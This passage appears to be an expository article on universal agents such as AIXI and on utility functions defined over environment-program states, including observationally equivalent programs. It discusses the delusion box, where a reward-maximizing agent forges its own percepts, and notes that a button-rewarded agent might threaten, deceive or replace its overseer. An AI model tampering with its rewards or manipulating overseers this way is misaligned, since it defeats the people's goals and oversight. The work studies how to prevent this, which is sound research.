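# Utility Functions on Program States When Different Programs Predict the Same Observations

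## Universal agents and environment programs

A universal agent is a mathematical idealization of a decision-maker that initially knows nothing about its surroundings except that some computer program could produce them. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff developed the underlying theory of prediction, which considers every possible program as an explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. From 2000 onwards, Marcus Hutter added decisions to the theory and called the resulting agent AIXI. Nobody can build AIXI, since no algorithm computes its choices exactly, but theorists use it to study ideal reasoning and goal-seeking. AIXI pursues an external reward signal. An agent could instead have goals that depend on what happens inside the programs it uses as hypotheses, but such goals become problematic when programs with different internal workings produce the same data.

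### Actions, percepts and environment programs

At each time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t$, which is everything the agent receives at that step. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) split each percept into an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a real number. The history is the sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ up to the present. A policy is a rule that maps any history to the next action.

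An environment program takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models it as a Turing machine, an abstract computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on tapes. The program reads actions from one tape and writes percepts to another. The heads on these two tapes move only forward, and the program must write its percept for one step before it reads the action for the next, so it can't change earlier percepts or react to actions that the agent has not yet taken.

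The program also has work tapes, which the agent never sees and on which the program can write, erase and go back any number of times. A program that simulates a chess opponent might store the position and thousands of candidate moves on its work tapes, while the agent receives a picture of the board and, at the end of a won game, a reward of 1. The program's behaviour is the complete map from action sequences to percepts, so it does not include the work tapes, even though they help to produce it.

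### Program length and weight

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the theory fixes one universal machine, the reference machine $U$, and measures the length of every program on it. A universal machine can imitate any other machine when given a description of it. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) uses a construction in which $U$ reads a code for some machine $T$, followed by an input $q$, and then does whatever $T$ would do with $q$. Infinitely many machines have this property, and the mathematics does not determine which one to use.

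Programs are strings of bits, and the set of programs is prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. A program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ has weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, the chance of producing $p$ by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Because the set is prefix-free, a run of coin flips can start with at most one program, so the weights add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). The agent can therefore use them as a prior, its degrees of belief before any evidence. Every program gets some weight, and a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 as much.

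### The universal mixture and its update

The universal mixture adds up the weights of all the programs that would have returned a given string of percepts:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})\,=\,e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $e_{1:t}$ are the first $t$ percepts and $a_{1:t}$ are the first $t$ actions. The double bar means that the agent supplies the actions as inputs and the mixture does not assign them probabilities. The probability of the next percept is the value of $\xi$ with that percept included, divided by its value without it.

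The agent learns by Bayes' rule in its simplest case. A deterministic program gives each percept a probability of 1 or 0, so the agent discards every program that got a percept wrong and rescales the weights of the rest to sum to 1. Suppose there are only three programs, and that actions and percepts are single bits.

| Program | Percept it returns | Code | Weight | Share at start | Share after step 2 |
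|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | always 1 | 00 | 1/4 | 4/7 | 0 |
| Echo | a copy of the action | 010 | 1/8 | 2/7 | 2/3 |
| Alternator | 1 at odd steps, 0 at even steps | 0110 | 1/16 | 1/7 | 1/3 |

At step 1 the agent plays 1. All three programs return 1, and a 1 arrives, so their shares don't change. At step 2 the agent plays 0. Constant returns 1, while Echo and Alternator return 0, so the mixture gives probability 4/7 to a 1 and 3/7 to a 0. A 0 arrives, which rules out Constant.

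Echo started with twice the weight of Alternator and still has twice its weight, because the update removes programs but never changes the ratio between the weights of two that survive. The update can separate two programs only when they predict different percepts, and whether that ever happens may depend on the agent's actions. At step 3, playing 0 would separate Echo from Alternator, but playing 1 would not, since both would return 1.

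### AIXI

For an agent that lives for $m$ steps, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the choice at step $k$ in one line, which in the present notation reads:

$$a_k \;:=\; \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the universal mixture's weight for one complete lifetime of percepts. This weight multiplies the total reward from step $k$ to the end of that lifetime. The alternating sums and maxima average over the percepts the environment might return and pick the best action at each step. They are in order of time because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action. AIXI therefore takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

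The reward $r_k$ is part of the percept $e_k$, so AIXI maximizes a function of the history. A program affects the value of that function only through the percepts it returns.

In the three-program example, suppose the percept is the reward and the agent's lifetime ends at step 3. If the agent plays 1, it receives 1 under either surviving program. If it plays 0, it receives 0 from Echo and 1 from Alternator, for an expected reward of 1/3. AIXI therefore plays 1, and its lifetime ends without it finding out which program was right. AIXI values finding out only insofar as the answer would bring more reward later.

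AIXI is optimal in a restricted sense. Other agents may do better in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward under the universal prior (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). This result depends on the prior, which in turn depends on the choice of reference machine.

### What a change of reference machine costs

The Kolmogorov complexity $K_U(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ on the machine $U$. Let $V$ be another universal machine. Someone can write an interpreter for $U$ that runs on $V$, and with this interpreter in front, every program for $U$ becomes a program for $V$. The same works in the other direction. If $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter, then for every $x$

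$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\;\le\; c$$

This is the invariance theorem. The constant $c$ depends on the two machines and not on $x$. A change of at most $c$ bits in the shortest length changes the weight $2^{-K(x)}$ by a factor of at most $2^c$. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* claims that $c$ is of reasonable size for reasonable machines. This is plausible for the machines people actually write down, but the paper does not define "reasonable" in a way that rules out other machines.

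The ratio of two hypotheses' weights is less stable than either weight alone. One shortest program can grow by $c$ bits while the other shrinks by $c$, so the ratio can change by a factor of $4^c$, which is about a million when $c = 10$. The same factor bounds the change in a single weight if all the weights are first divided by their sum, as in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026).

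A factor of a million sounds ruinous, yet a predictor hardly suffers from it. Take an endless sequence of bits that some program of length $\ell$ produces, and a predictor that always bets on the bit favoured by the larger weight of surviving programs. The argument, a version of one in Hutter's 2011 article, goes as follows:

1. At the start the total weight of all programs is at most 1.
2. Whenever the predictor is wrong, at least half of the surviving weight was wrong or silent, and drops out.
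3. The program that produces the sequence is never wrong, so the total can never fall below its weight, $2^{-\ell}$.
4. A quantity that starts at 1 or less can halve at most $\ell$ times before it reaches $2^{-\ell}$.

The predictor therefore makes at most $\ell$ errors in total. If the shortest program for the sequence has 1,000 bits on $U$, a predictor based on $U$ makes at most 1,000 errors, and one based on $V$ makes at most $1{,}000 + c$. For sequences with real randomness, a similar bound holds for the sum of squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities. Li and Teng write that this sum is of the order of the complexity of the true law, however long the sequence is.

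Even for prediction, the guarantee bounds only the number of errors, not when they occur. Leike and Hutter point out that a predictor with a lifetime shorter than the shortest program is not guaranteed to get anything right. No comparable theorem exists for agents that act, and a badly chosen reference machine can do lasting harm.

The predictor's errors are limited because a program loses its influence as soon as it predicts wrongly. If two programs always predict the same data, the ratio of their weights never changes, but this doesn't make the predictor less accurate, since both programs lead to the same prediction.

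### Programs or probability laws

So far the mixture has been a sum over programs, but much of the literature writes it as a sum over semimeasures. A semimeasure is like a probability measure, except that the probabilities of a string's possible continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. After some history, for example, a semimeasure might give probability 0.5 to a 0 and 0.4 to a 1. The missing 0.1 is the chance that no further percept comes. Such gaps are hard to avoid when working with programs, because some programs compute forever without writing another symbol, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance.

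Leike and Hutter treat the gap as mostly a technical device. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that some people interpret it as a chance of death, and that an agent with a utility for every possible history has to adopt some interpretation of it.

In semimeasure form the universal mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;=\;\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

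where $\nu$ runs over all semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that identifies $\nu$ in a standard list. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give both forms with actions as inputs, and the two agree up to a constant factor.

A sum over deterministic programs can replace a sum over random laws. Troiani and Murfet (2026) observe in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that the programs in the sum include samplers, which read their code and then read further bits as if they were coin flips. For example, a 20-bit code can be an instruction to copy out whatever follows. For the next three percepts, it yields eight 23-bit programs, one for each possible string, each with weight $2^{-23}$. Together they have weight $2^{-20}$ and act exactly like one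 fair coin of that weight. The randomness now comes from the agent's uncertainty about which of the eight programs it faces.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove this for sequences without actions in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. Every program for $U$ consists of a code for some machine followed by an input to that machine. If the programs are grouped by machine code, the inputs within each group, weighted by length, behave like coin flips fed into that machine. Each group therefore contributes a semimeasure, with a weight set by the length of its machine code. They also prove the converse, that every universal mixture of semimeasures exactly equals the program sum of some universal machine.

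However, a mixture's predictions do not determine how its weight is divided among hypotheses. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares two ways of weighting semimeasures. One uses the shortest description of a semimeasure $\nu$, giving it weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The other uses the total probability that random code specifies $\nu$, which also counts longer descriptions. Both produce the same mixture over sequences up to a constant factor. When the reference machine changes, the shortest-description weights change by at most a constant factor, but this is not guaranteed for the total-probability weights.

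An agent like AIXI needs only the probabilities of percepts, so for it the choice between programs and semimeasures is mostly a matter of convenience. A deterministic program has an internal state at every time step, made up of the symbols on its work tapes, the positions of its heads and its place in the table of rules. A semimeasure has no such state because it is a function from actions and percepts to numbers, so a utility function that depends on internal states must be defined on programs.

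## Utility defined on the internal states of a program

An agent that values only its percepts has no reason to prefer a real success to a fake that produces the same percepts. Several people have therefore proposed defining the utility function on what happens inside the environment program instead. Such a state-based utility could depend on a work-tape variable that represents a patient's health, regardless of the readings on the agent's instruments.

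### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models the convincing fake with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, called the inner environment. Each action consists of an ordinary action for the inner environment and a small program that the box runs on whatever the inner environment sends back. The agent receives only the box's output. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can tell it to output the maximum reward at every step.

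An agent that maximizes reward will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $P$ be the agent's probability that there is a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if every world without a box pays the full reward. Using the box is therefore better when

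$$P \;>\; \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work switches by the time $P$ passes 2/3, and one that expects 0.9 switches by the time $P$ passes about 0.91.

Ring and Orseau also considered an agent whose goal is a pattern of percepts, with each step of delay halving the goal's value. If the agent can reach the goal with three forged percepts, or with ten actions without the box, it uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128. An agent that wants to predict its percepts correctly has the box produce an easy sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge, by looking for percepts it considers improbable, does not use the box all the time, because it soon has nothing left to learn from a box that runs the agent's own program. Ring and Orseau call these results arguments, not proofs, but the conclusion about reward is hard to avoid because it assumes little more than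 that the box can rewrite the reward.

### Valuing actions as well as percepts

*Universal agents and utility functions* (Anja Heinisch, 2012) replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function on the whole history of actions and percepts. If a person rewards an agent by pressing a button, the agent may learn to threaten or deceive that person, or have someone more compliant replace them. A history-based utility function needs no button. It also depends on the agent's own actions, so it can penalize those that look like tampering. However, the designer would have to foresee every form of tampering, because the agent would exploit any that the penalties missed.

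Consider an agent that has to fill a water tank and can act only once. It can run the pump, or it can paint the gauge so that it reads "full". The reading is the percept, and the tank is a variable on the program's work tapes. The agent has three hypotheses:

| Program | Weight | Share | Pumping: gauge, tank | Painting: gauge, tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 1/4 | 4/7 | full, full | full, empty |
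| Pump dead | 1/8 | 2/7 | empty, empty | full, empty |
| Pump dead, gauge stuck on "full" | 1/16 | 1/7 | full, empty | full, empty |

If a full reading is worth 1, pumping has an expected utility of 5/7 and painting has 1, so the agent paints. If a full tank is worth 1, pumping has 4/7 and painting has 0, so the agent pumps.

### Mennen's agent

Alex Mennen's *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* (2012) notes that the environment program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, including the percepts. A utility function therefore needs only these two inputs, written $u(p, a_{1:m})$, and running the program with those actions gives the rest.

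The difficulty is where to put it. In AIXI's formula the rewards stand outside the sum over programs, where $p$ has no meaning. Mennen gets round this in three steps:

1. Write the universal mixture out as a sum over programs. Strictly, the agent needs probabilities conditional on the history so far, but the divisor is the same for every action and does not affect which is best.
2. Move the rewards inside that sum. This changes nothing, because all the programs in it return the same percepts and so the same rewards.
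3. Replace the rewards by $u(p, a_{1:m})$.

The result is

$$a_k \;:=\; \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} u(p,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is still the reference machine. Mennen assumes that $u$ is bounded, so that the infinite sum converges, and mentions a similar formulation by Hay from 2005.

To value a full tank, $u$ needs a readout, which is a rule for locating the tank in the program's internal states and reading its level. The readout is trivial for three hand-written programs. Mennen's agent needs one that works on every program, since any program might be the world, and Mennen leaves open how to write it.

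Mennen concluded that such an agent is in no danger of falsifying its own percepts. In the comments, Heinisch objected that this holds only if the designer can specify which environments contain delusion boxes. Mennen replied that some programs will mimic another program's communication with the agent while doing something else in the background, and that the agent considers both. In the tank example, the program with the stuck gauge mimics the one in which everything works, because both return "full" whatever the agent does. The agent considers both, but weights them in a ratio of 4 to 1 based entirely on their lengths.

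### Hibbard's agent

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed a kind of utility function closer to what an engineer might build. The idea came from introspection. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight and silent, so Hibbard supposes that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. This judgement is based on a mental model of the dogs, and observations matter only as evidence for the model.

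Hibbard's environment programs are stochastic, meaning that they make random choices as they run. One kind is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. After a history $h$, the agent selects the single most probable program:

$$\lambda(h) \;:=\; \arg\max_{q}\; P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $\rho(q)$ is the prior, $2^{-|q|}$ for a program of $|q|$ bits, and $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ returns the percepts in $h$ when it receives the actions in $h$. For instance, if a program returns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 at every step, the percepts 1, 0, 1 have probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

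Call the selected program $q_0$. Many sequences of internal states $z$ may fit the same history, because $q_0$ makes random choices. The utility of a history is an average over them:

$$u(h)\;:=\;\sum_{z} P(z\mid h, q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

If a full tank has utility 1 and an empty one 0, and $q_0$ gives a probability of 0.9 that the tank is full after $h$, then $u(h)$ is 0.9.

Unlike the universal mixture, $\lambda(h)$ is computable. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a second 2012 paper by Hibbard, proves this for programs with finite memory. A table that lists the percepts in order is a program that always fits the history perfectly. Suppose this table has $n$ bits. The proof gives each program $q$ a prior of $4^{-|q|}$, so the table scores $4^{-n}$ and every longer program scores less. A search through the finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits therefore finds the highest-scoring program,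 $\lambda(h)$.

Hibbard's construction and Mennen's are closely related. A stochastic program $q$ corresponds to a group of deterministic programs that have the same code but different coin flips. The product $P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$ is the group's remaining weight after $h$. Hibbard's agent picks the heaviest group and averages utility over its members that are consistent with $h$, while Mennen's agent averages over all the groups.

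Because the agent has to learn its model, the designer cannot write the readout in terms of that model's variables. Hibbard suggests instead giving the agent specifications, such as a person's name, address and photographs, which it matches to structures in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write any specifications. Hibbard expects the method to work in the physical world but not in arbitrary environments, and supports this with two small examples, one of them a world of three bits, but gives no general proof.

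A model can be wrong, but Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

Hibbard also explains that agents with model-based utility functions can resist the delusion box because those functions depend on actions as well as observations, while the utility functions of the self-deluding agents depend on observations alone. In the tank example, painting always gives a full reading and pumping usually does. Taking the action into account lets a utility function penalize painting without penalizing successful pumping, which it couldn't do from the reading alone.

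### The same choices from a history-based utility

If seeing the actions is enough to defeat the box, a history-based utility should be able to do the same work as a state-based one. Heinisch suggested as much under Mennen's post, at first with a formula that simply added up $u(p,a_{1:m})$ over all the programs that fit the history. Mennen pointed out that the weights were missing, and after a short exchange the two agreed on

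$$\bar u(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)\;:=\;\frac{1}{\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})}\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} u(p,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(p)}$$

This is the weighted average of the state-based utility over the programs that fit the history, using each program's own weight. An agent that maximizes $\bar u$ makes the same choices as Mennen's agent. The proof replaces the rewards in AIXI's formula with $\bar u$. For each complete history, the formula then multiplies $\bar u$ by $\xi$, which cancels the divisor and leaves the inner sum of Mennen's formula. The two formulas therefore agree term by term, so every action has the same value in both. If no program fits a history, that history's term is zero in both formulas, and $\bar u$ can take any value there.

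Conversely, any history-based utility $v$ can be expressed as a utility on program states by letting $u(p,a_{1:m})$ be the value of $v$ on the history that $p$ produces from the actions $a_{1:m}$. For finite lifetimes, then, the two kinds of utility can produce the same patterns of choice.

In the tank example, $\bar u$ is 0 for painting and 0 for pumping followed by an empty reading. For pumping followed by a full reading it is

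$$\frac{1/4\cdot 1 \;+\; 1/16\cdot 0}{1/4+1/16}\;=\;\frac{4}{5}$$

The chance of a full reading after pumping is 5/7, so pumping has an expected utility of 5/7 × 4/5, or 4/7, as before.

The value 4/5 is the working program's share of the total prior weight of the two programs that return "full" after pumping. The designer did not assign this value to anything, since the state-based utility takes only the values 0 and 1. If the program with the stuck gauge were two bits shorter, its weight would be 1/4 and $\bar u$ would drop to 1/2, even though the designer would care just as much about full tanks. Because $\bar u$ depends on the prior weights, an agent that used this $\bar u$ with a different prior would generally no longer maximize the chance of a full tank.

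### What the average costs in computability

Suppose that $u$ is computable and never negative. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's term to the sum in Mennen's formula whenever it finds that the program fits the history. The running total never decreases, so it approaches the true value from below.

The same procedure doesn't work for $\bar u$, because the divisor $\xi$ rises as well. If the program with the stuck gauge is found first, the estimate for a full reading after pumping is 0. It jumps to 4/5 when the working program is found. In the full mixture, it would fall again with the next program that has an empty tank, and it would keep rising and falling as more programs were found. The estimates converge, but the computation never shows whether the current one is too high or too low. This doesn't affect the agent's choices, because $\xi$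 cancels when the agent evaluates its actions, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to write down the history-based utility as a function in its own right.

### Whether semimeasures are enough

The same agent cannot always be written with semimeasures in place of programs, even if each semimeasure $\nu$ has its own utility function $u_\nu$ on histories, because semimeasures have no internal states. In the one-step tank example, the working program and the one with the stuck gauge return the same percept for each action, so they define the same $\nu$. For any given action, $u_\nu$ would have to assign them the same utility, although the tank is full in one and empty in the other.

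A utility function on programs could even assign higher utility when the machine's head prints zeros on a stretch of tape that the agent never reads. Semimeasures would suffice if each hypothesis consisted of a deterministic program and a noisy channel through which the agent observes it, because the program would still specify the underlying events.

### When every program is an approximation

The discussion so far has assumed that the true world is one of the programs in the mixture. But a world that contains the agent may be at least as complex as the agent, and AIXI is not computable, so perhaps no program reproduces such a world exactly. Programs that approximate the world may still predict the percepts correctly. The utility function, however, would then never receive the true state of the world as input. It would receive the states of programs selected for predicting percepts well,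 which may be wrong about the things utility depends on. For example, a program could reproduce every reading of the gauge from statistics of past readings without modeling the tank.

Hibbard's remark about the hair dryer does not answer this objection. Someone who makes that mistake has badly wrong expectations about what comes next, so experience could in principle correct them, whereas a model without a tank may never predict a wrong reading. One could assume that utility changes only a little when an approximation replaces the true world, but this amounts to assuming the point in question, that whatever predicts the gauge well also represents the tank well.

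### Wyeth and Hutter's general utilities

Thirteen years after Mennen's post, Wyeth and Hutter gave AIXI a general utility function on histories in their paper on value under ignorance. They list the earlier proposals by Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau and write, "Our work subsumes all of these examples." In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth writes that their treatment is apparently the first that is general and rigorous, and that it is probably not easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful.

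Their utility function takes a finite or infinite history as input, not a program, and returns a non-negative number. Even so, it comes close to literally "subsuming" Hibbard's proposal. Once the agent settles on $q_0$, the average over internal states is a function of the history, and Hibbard defines it as one. If the agent later learns a new model, its utility function changes, so a single fixed function no longer describes it.

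The lemma is necessary for Mennen's agent. With a finite lifetime, $\bar u$ is a history-based utility that leads to the same choices, so their framework covers the agent's behaviour. $\bar u$ can include the prior, since the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent is minus the prior probability of the history. The translation must also assign a utility to programs that stop producing output before the lifetime ends. Mennen's formula leaves these programs out of the sum, which is equivalent to giving them a utility of zero. Wyeth and Hutter make this choice explicit.

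If the agent's lifetime is endless, a best policy may not exist. Mennen gives an example, and Wyeth and Hutter give essentially the same one. The agent receives $1-1/n$ if it first takes a certain action at step $n$, and 0 if it never takes it. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever is worst. Mennen excludes such cases by requiring utility to be continuous in the actions. For each program, as action sequences agree with a limit sequence for more and more steps, their utilities must approach the utility of the limit. Wyeth and Hutter require the same of histories.

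The two conditions are not equivalent. Let $p^*$ be a program that returns 1 forever, whatever the agent does, and let $u$ be 1 if the world is $p^*$ and 0 otherwise. This utility does not depend on the actions, so it meets Mennen's condition. Its average $\bar u$ over an endless history of 1s is the share of $p^*$ among the programs that never return anything else, which is positive. If a 0 arrives, $\bar u$ drops to 0, and the drop does not shrink as the 0 comes later. So $\bar u$ is not continuous on histories and falls outside Wyeth and Hutter's definition.

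This problem can be avoided for many utilities. Suppose $u$ is a discounted sum in which each step contributes a bounded amount that depends on the program's states up to that step. We can average each step's contribution over the programs that survive at that step, then add up the averages. The new function has the same expected value as $u$ under every policy, and it is continuous because the distant future can change it only slightly.

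The result about computation carries over less directly. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a computer can approximate the utility function from below, it can also approximate the agent's expected utility from below. In general, a computer can't approximate $\bar u$ from below. It can still approximate the expected utility of Mennen's agent from below when the agent's lifetime is finite and its utility is computable and non-negative. This follows from the sum over programs, where the divisor cancels, rather than from their theorem.

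Their framework therefore takes from Mennen only the agent's behaviour under one fixed prior. It treats 4/5 as the given utility of pumping and then seeing a full gauge. Recalculating that number for another reference machine would require going back to the two programs that return the same reading, only one of which has a full tank.

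## Programs that no experiment can tell apart

An agent unsure which of two programs is the world can often find out by acting and observing the result. In the one-step tank example, however, it cannot tell the working program from the one with the stuck gauge. An agent may be unable to tell two programs apart for now, for as long as it keeps to its policy, or permanently, depending on how far the programs agree.

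### Three grades of agreement

The weakest grade is agreement on the history so far. Two programs agree on the history if both return the percepts the agent has received when given the actions it has taken. Echo and Alternator agree on the history after two steps of the three-program example.

Two programs may also agree under a particular policy, so that an agent following it receives the same percepts from both forever. Suppose the agent always plays 1 at odd steps and 0 at even steps. Echo returns the agent's actions, producing 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while Alternator returns the same sequence regardless of the actions. The agent never learns which program it faces, although it could find out at any time by breaking its pattern once. AIXI can end up in this position if breaking the pattern would not increase its expected reward.

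Observational equivalence is agreement under every sequence of actions:

$$U(p,a_{1:t})\;=\;U(q,a_{1:t})\qquad\text{for all } t \text{ and all } a_{1:t}$$

An experiment in which each action depends on earlier percepts can't distinguish equivalent programs either. The agent's first action is the same with both programs because it hasn't received any percepts yet. Both programs then return the same percept, so the agent takes the same second action, and this continues at every step. Choosing actions at random doesn't help, since the programs return the same percepts for any sequence of actions. Two programs that make random choices of their own are equivalent if, for every sequence of actions, any given string of percepts is as likely with one program as with the other.

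An agent can also be permanently unable to tell apart programs that are not equivalent. For example, a program might hold two bits, $x$ and $y$. It returns $x$ if the agent's first action is 0 and $y$ if it is 1, then erases both bits and always returns 0. There are four versions of this program, one for each pair of bits, and for any two of them, some first action would tell them apart. But the agent has only one first action, so two versions always fit what it observes, and no later action can distinguish them because the bits are gone.

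According to *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, Edward Moore proved in 1956 that there is a machine for which any two given states can be distinguished by some experiment, but no experiment determines which state the machine started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which an experimenter can measure an electron's position or its velocity but not both. In such cases the agent could have learned either fact by acting differently at the start, but no course of action would have revealed the difference between observationally equivalent programs.

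### A sealed box

The simplest way to make an equivalent pair is to add something that never affects a percept. Let a program's state consist of a main part $x_t$ and a single bit $b_t$ inside a box, with the rules

$$x_t=f(x_{t-1},a_t),\qquad e_t=g(x_t),\qquad b_t=b_{t-1}$$

Suppose two copies of this program differ only in the bit. The bit appears in neither $f$ nor $g$, so if both copies start with the same $x_0$ and receive the same actions, they have the same $x_t$ at every step and return the same percepts.

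The box in the program is sealed because its contents cannot affect any percept, whatever the agent does. A locked box in a real room would not be sealed in this sense, because the agent could break it open, weigh it or X-ray it. The agent's actions can still affect what is inside the sealed box. For example, the box could hold a simulated city whose lights depend on a lever the agent controls, even though the agent never perceives any sign of the city. Pulling the lever could turn the lights on in one program and off in an equivalent one, so a utility function that depends on the lights would favour opposite actions in the two programs.

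Equivalence also depends on which actions the agent can take. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the result of the one it chose. Suppose the options are two slot machines. In one program, a fair coin toss each round decides whether both machines pay or neither does. In another, exactly one machine pays each round, and a fair coin toss decides which. Whichever machine the agent plays, it wins with probability 1/2, independently of all earlier rounds, so the programs are equivalent. Yet at least one machine pays in every round of the second program, compared with only about half the rounds of the first.

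*Plans of Action* similarly concludes that an agent's preferences among strategies for a bandit problem determine its beliefs about each machine separately, but not about how the machines' results depend on one another. If the agent gained an action that showed both machines' results at once, the two programs would no longer be equivalent.

### A hidden bit and its negation

Someone might hope to deal with sealed boxes by deleting whatever has no effect on the percepts. This would not help with programs that differ only in how they encode a state that does affect them. One of Hibbard's two small examples, the world of three bits, shows the problem. Its bits $s$, $r$ and $v$ change according to

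$$s_t=r_{t-1}\oplus v_{t-1},\qquad r_t=s_{t-1},\qquad v_t=r_{t-1}$$

where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The rule for $s$ holds with probability 0.99 at each step, and otherwise $s$ takes the opposite value.

The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. It also has a simple delusion box, a switch that replaces both readings with values the agent chooses. If the agent always left the switch on, it would see only those values, so any two sets of rules for the three bits would predict the same observations. Turning the switch off would let it tell many of these sets of rules apart.

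At every step the agent also guesses a bit. It gets utility 1 if the guess equals the environment variable it doesn't observe, and 0 otherwise. In the program above, that variable is $r$.

Now replace $r$ by its negation, $w=1-r$, and rewrite the rules to match:

$$s_t=1-(w_{t-1}\oplus v_{t-1}),\qquad w_t=1-s_{t-1},\qquad v_t=1-w_{t-1}$$

Again the rule for $s$ holds with probability 0.99. As long as no error occurs, both programs go through the same cycle of seven readings:

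| Step | $s$ (seen) | $v$ (seen) | $r$ in the original | $w$ in the rewritten program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The match holds even when errors occur. Substituting $1-r$ for $w$ turns each new rule back into the old one, so if the programs start with the same $s$ and $v$ and with $w=1-r$, they keep this relation after every step. An error that flips $s$ in one program corresponds to an equally probable error that flips it in the other. The switch works the same way in both. All percepts therefore have the same probabilities in both programs under every sequence of actions.

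The two programs, however, have opposite best guesses. In the original program $r_t$ equals $s_{t-1}$, so the agent gets full utility by repeating the last $s$ it saw. In the rewritten program the unobserved variable is $w_t=1-s_{t-1}$, so the agent gets full utility by guessing the opposite of the last $s$ it saw. Guesses that score 1 at every step in one program score 0 at every step in the other.

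Hibbard proves that the agent in this example leaves the switch off, because it has to see $s$ and $v$ to know the hidden bit. The same proof works for $w$, since knowing $w$ amounts to knowing $r$. So basing utility on the model protects the agent from self-delusion under both encodings, but it does not determine which of two opposite goals the agent has.

Negation is one of 16 ways to re-encode the hidden bit, because for each of the four combinations of $s$ and $v$, the new bit can equal either $r$ or its opposite. Another is $r\oplus s$, which is 1 exactly when $s$ has just changed. If this were the unobserved variable, the agent would have to guess whether $s$ was about to change, and the random errors would limit its accuracy to 99%. The encoding can therefore affect how much utility the agent can attain as well as which actions attain it.

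To support the claim that the agent will learn the version with $r$, Hibbard argues as follows:

1. Two bits have only four combinations, so they cannot explain a cycle of seven.
2. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the right place. The memory must therefore be in the environment and not in the readings, and it needs at least three bits.
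3. The shortest possible rules for these bits use one operation on two bits and two plain assignments. A short computer program tried all 1,458 candidates of this form, and only the original rules produced the observed cycle.

The first two steps apply to both encodings. The third excludes $w$ only because the search left out negation, on the grounds that it makes rules longer. Negation does make rules longer in Hibbard's language. In the rewritten program, the rules for $w$ and $v$ each need a "not", while the rule for $s$ only swaps the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01.

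But a language could instead have plain assignment invert the bit, as an inverter does in an electronic circuit, and require an extra symbol for an exact copy. The rules with $w$ would then be two symbols shorter than the rules with $r$. The argument for $r$ therefore depends on rule length in one Boolean language, and observing the environment for longer would not strengthen it.

### A coin and an urn

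The states of the program with $r$ correspond one-to-one to the states of the program with $w$, but other equivalent programs can describe entirely different kinds of things.

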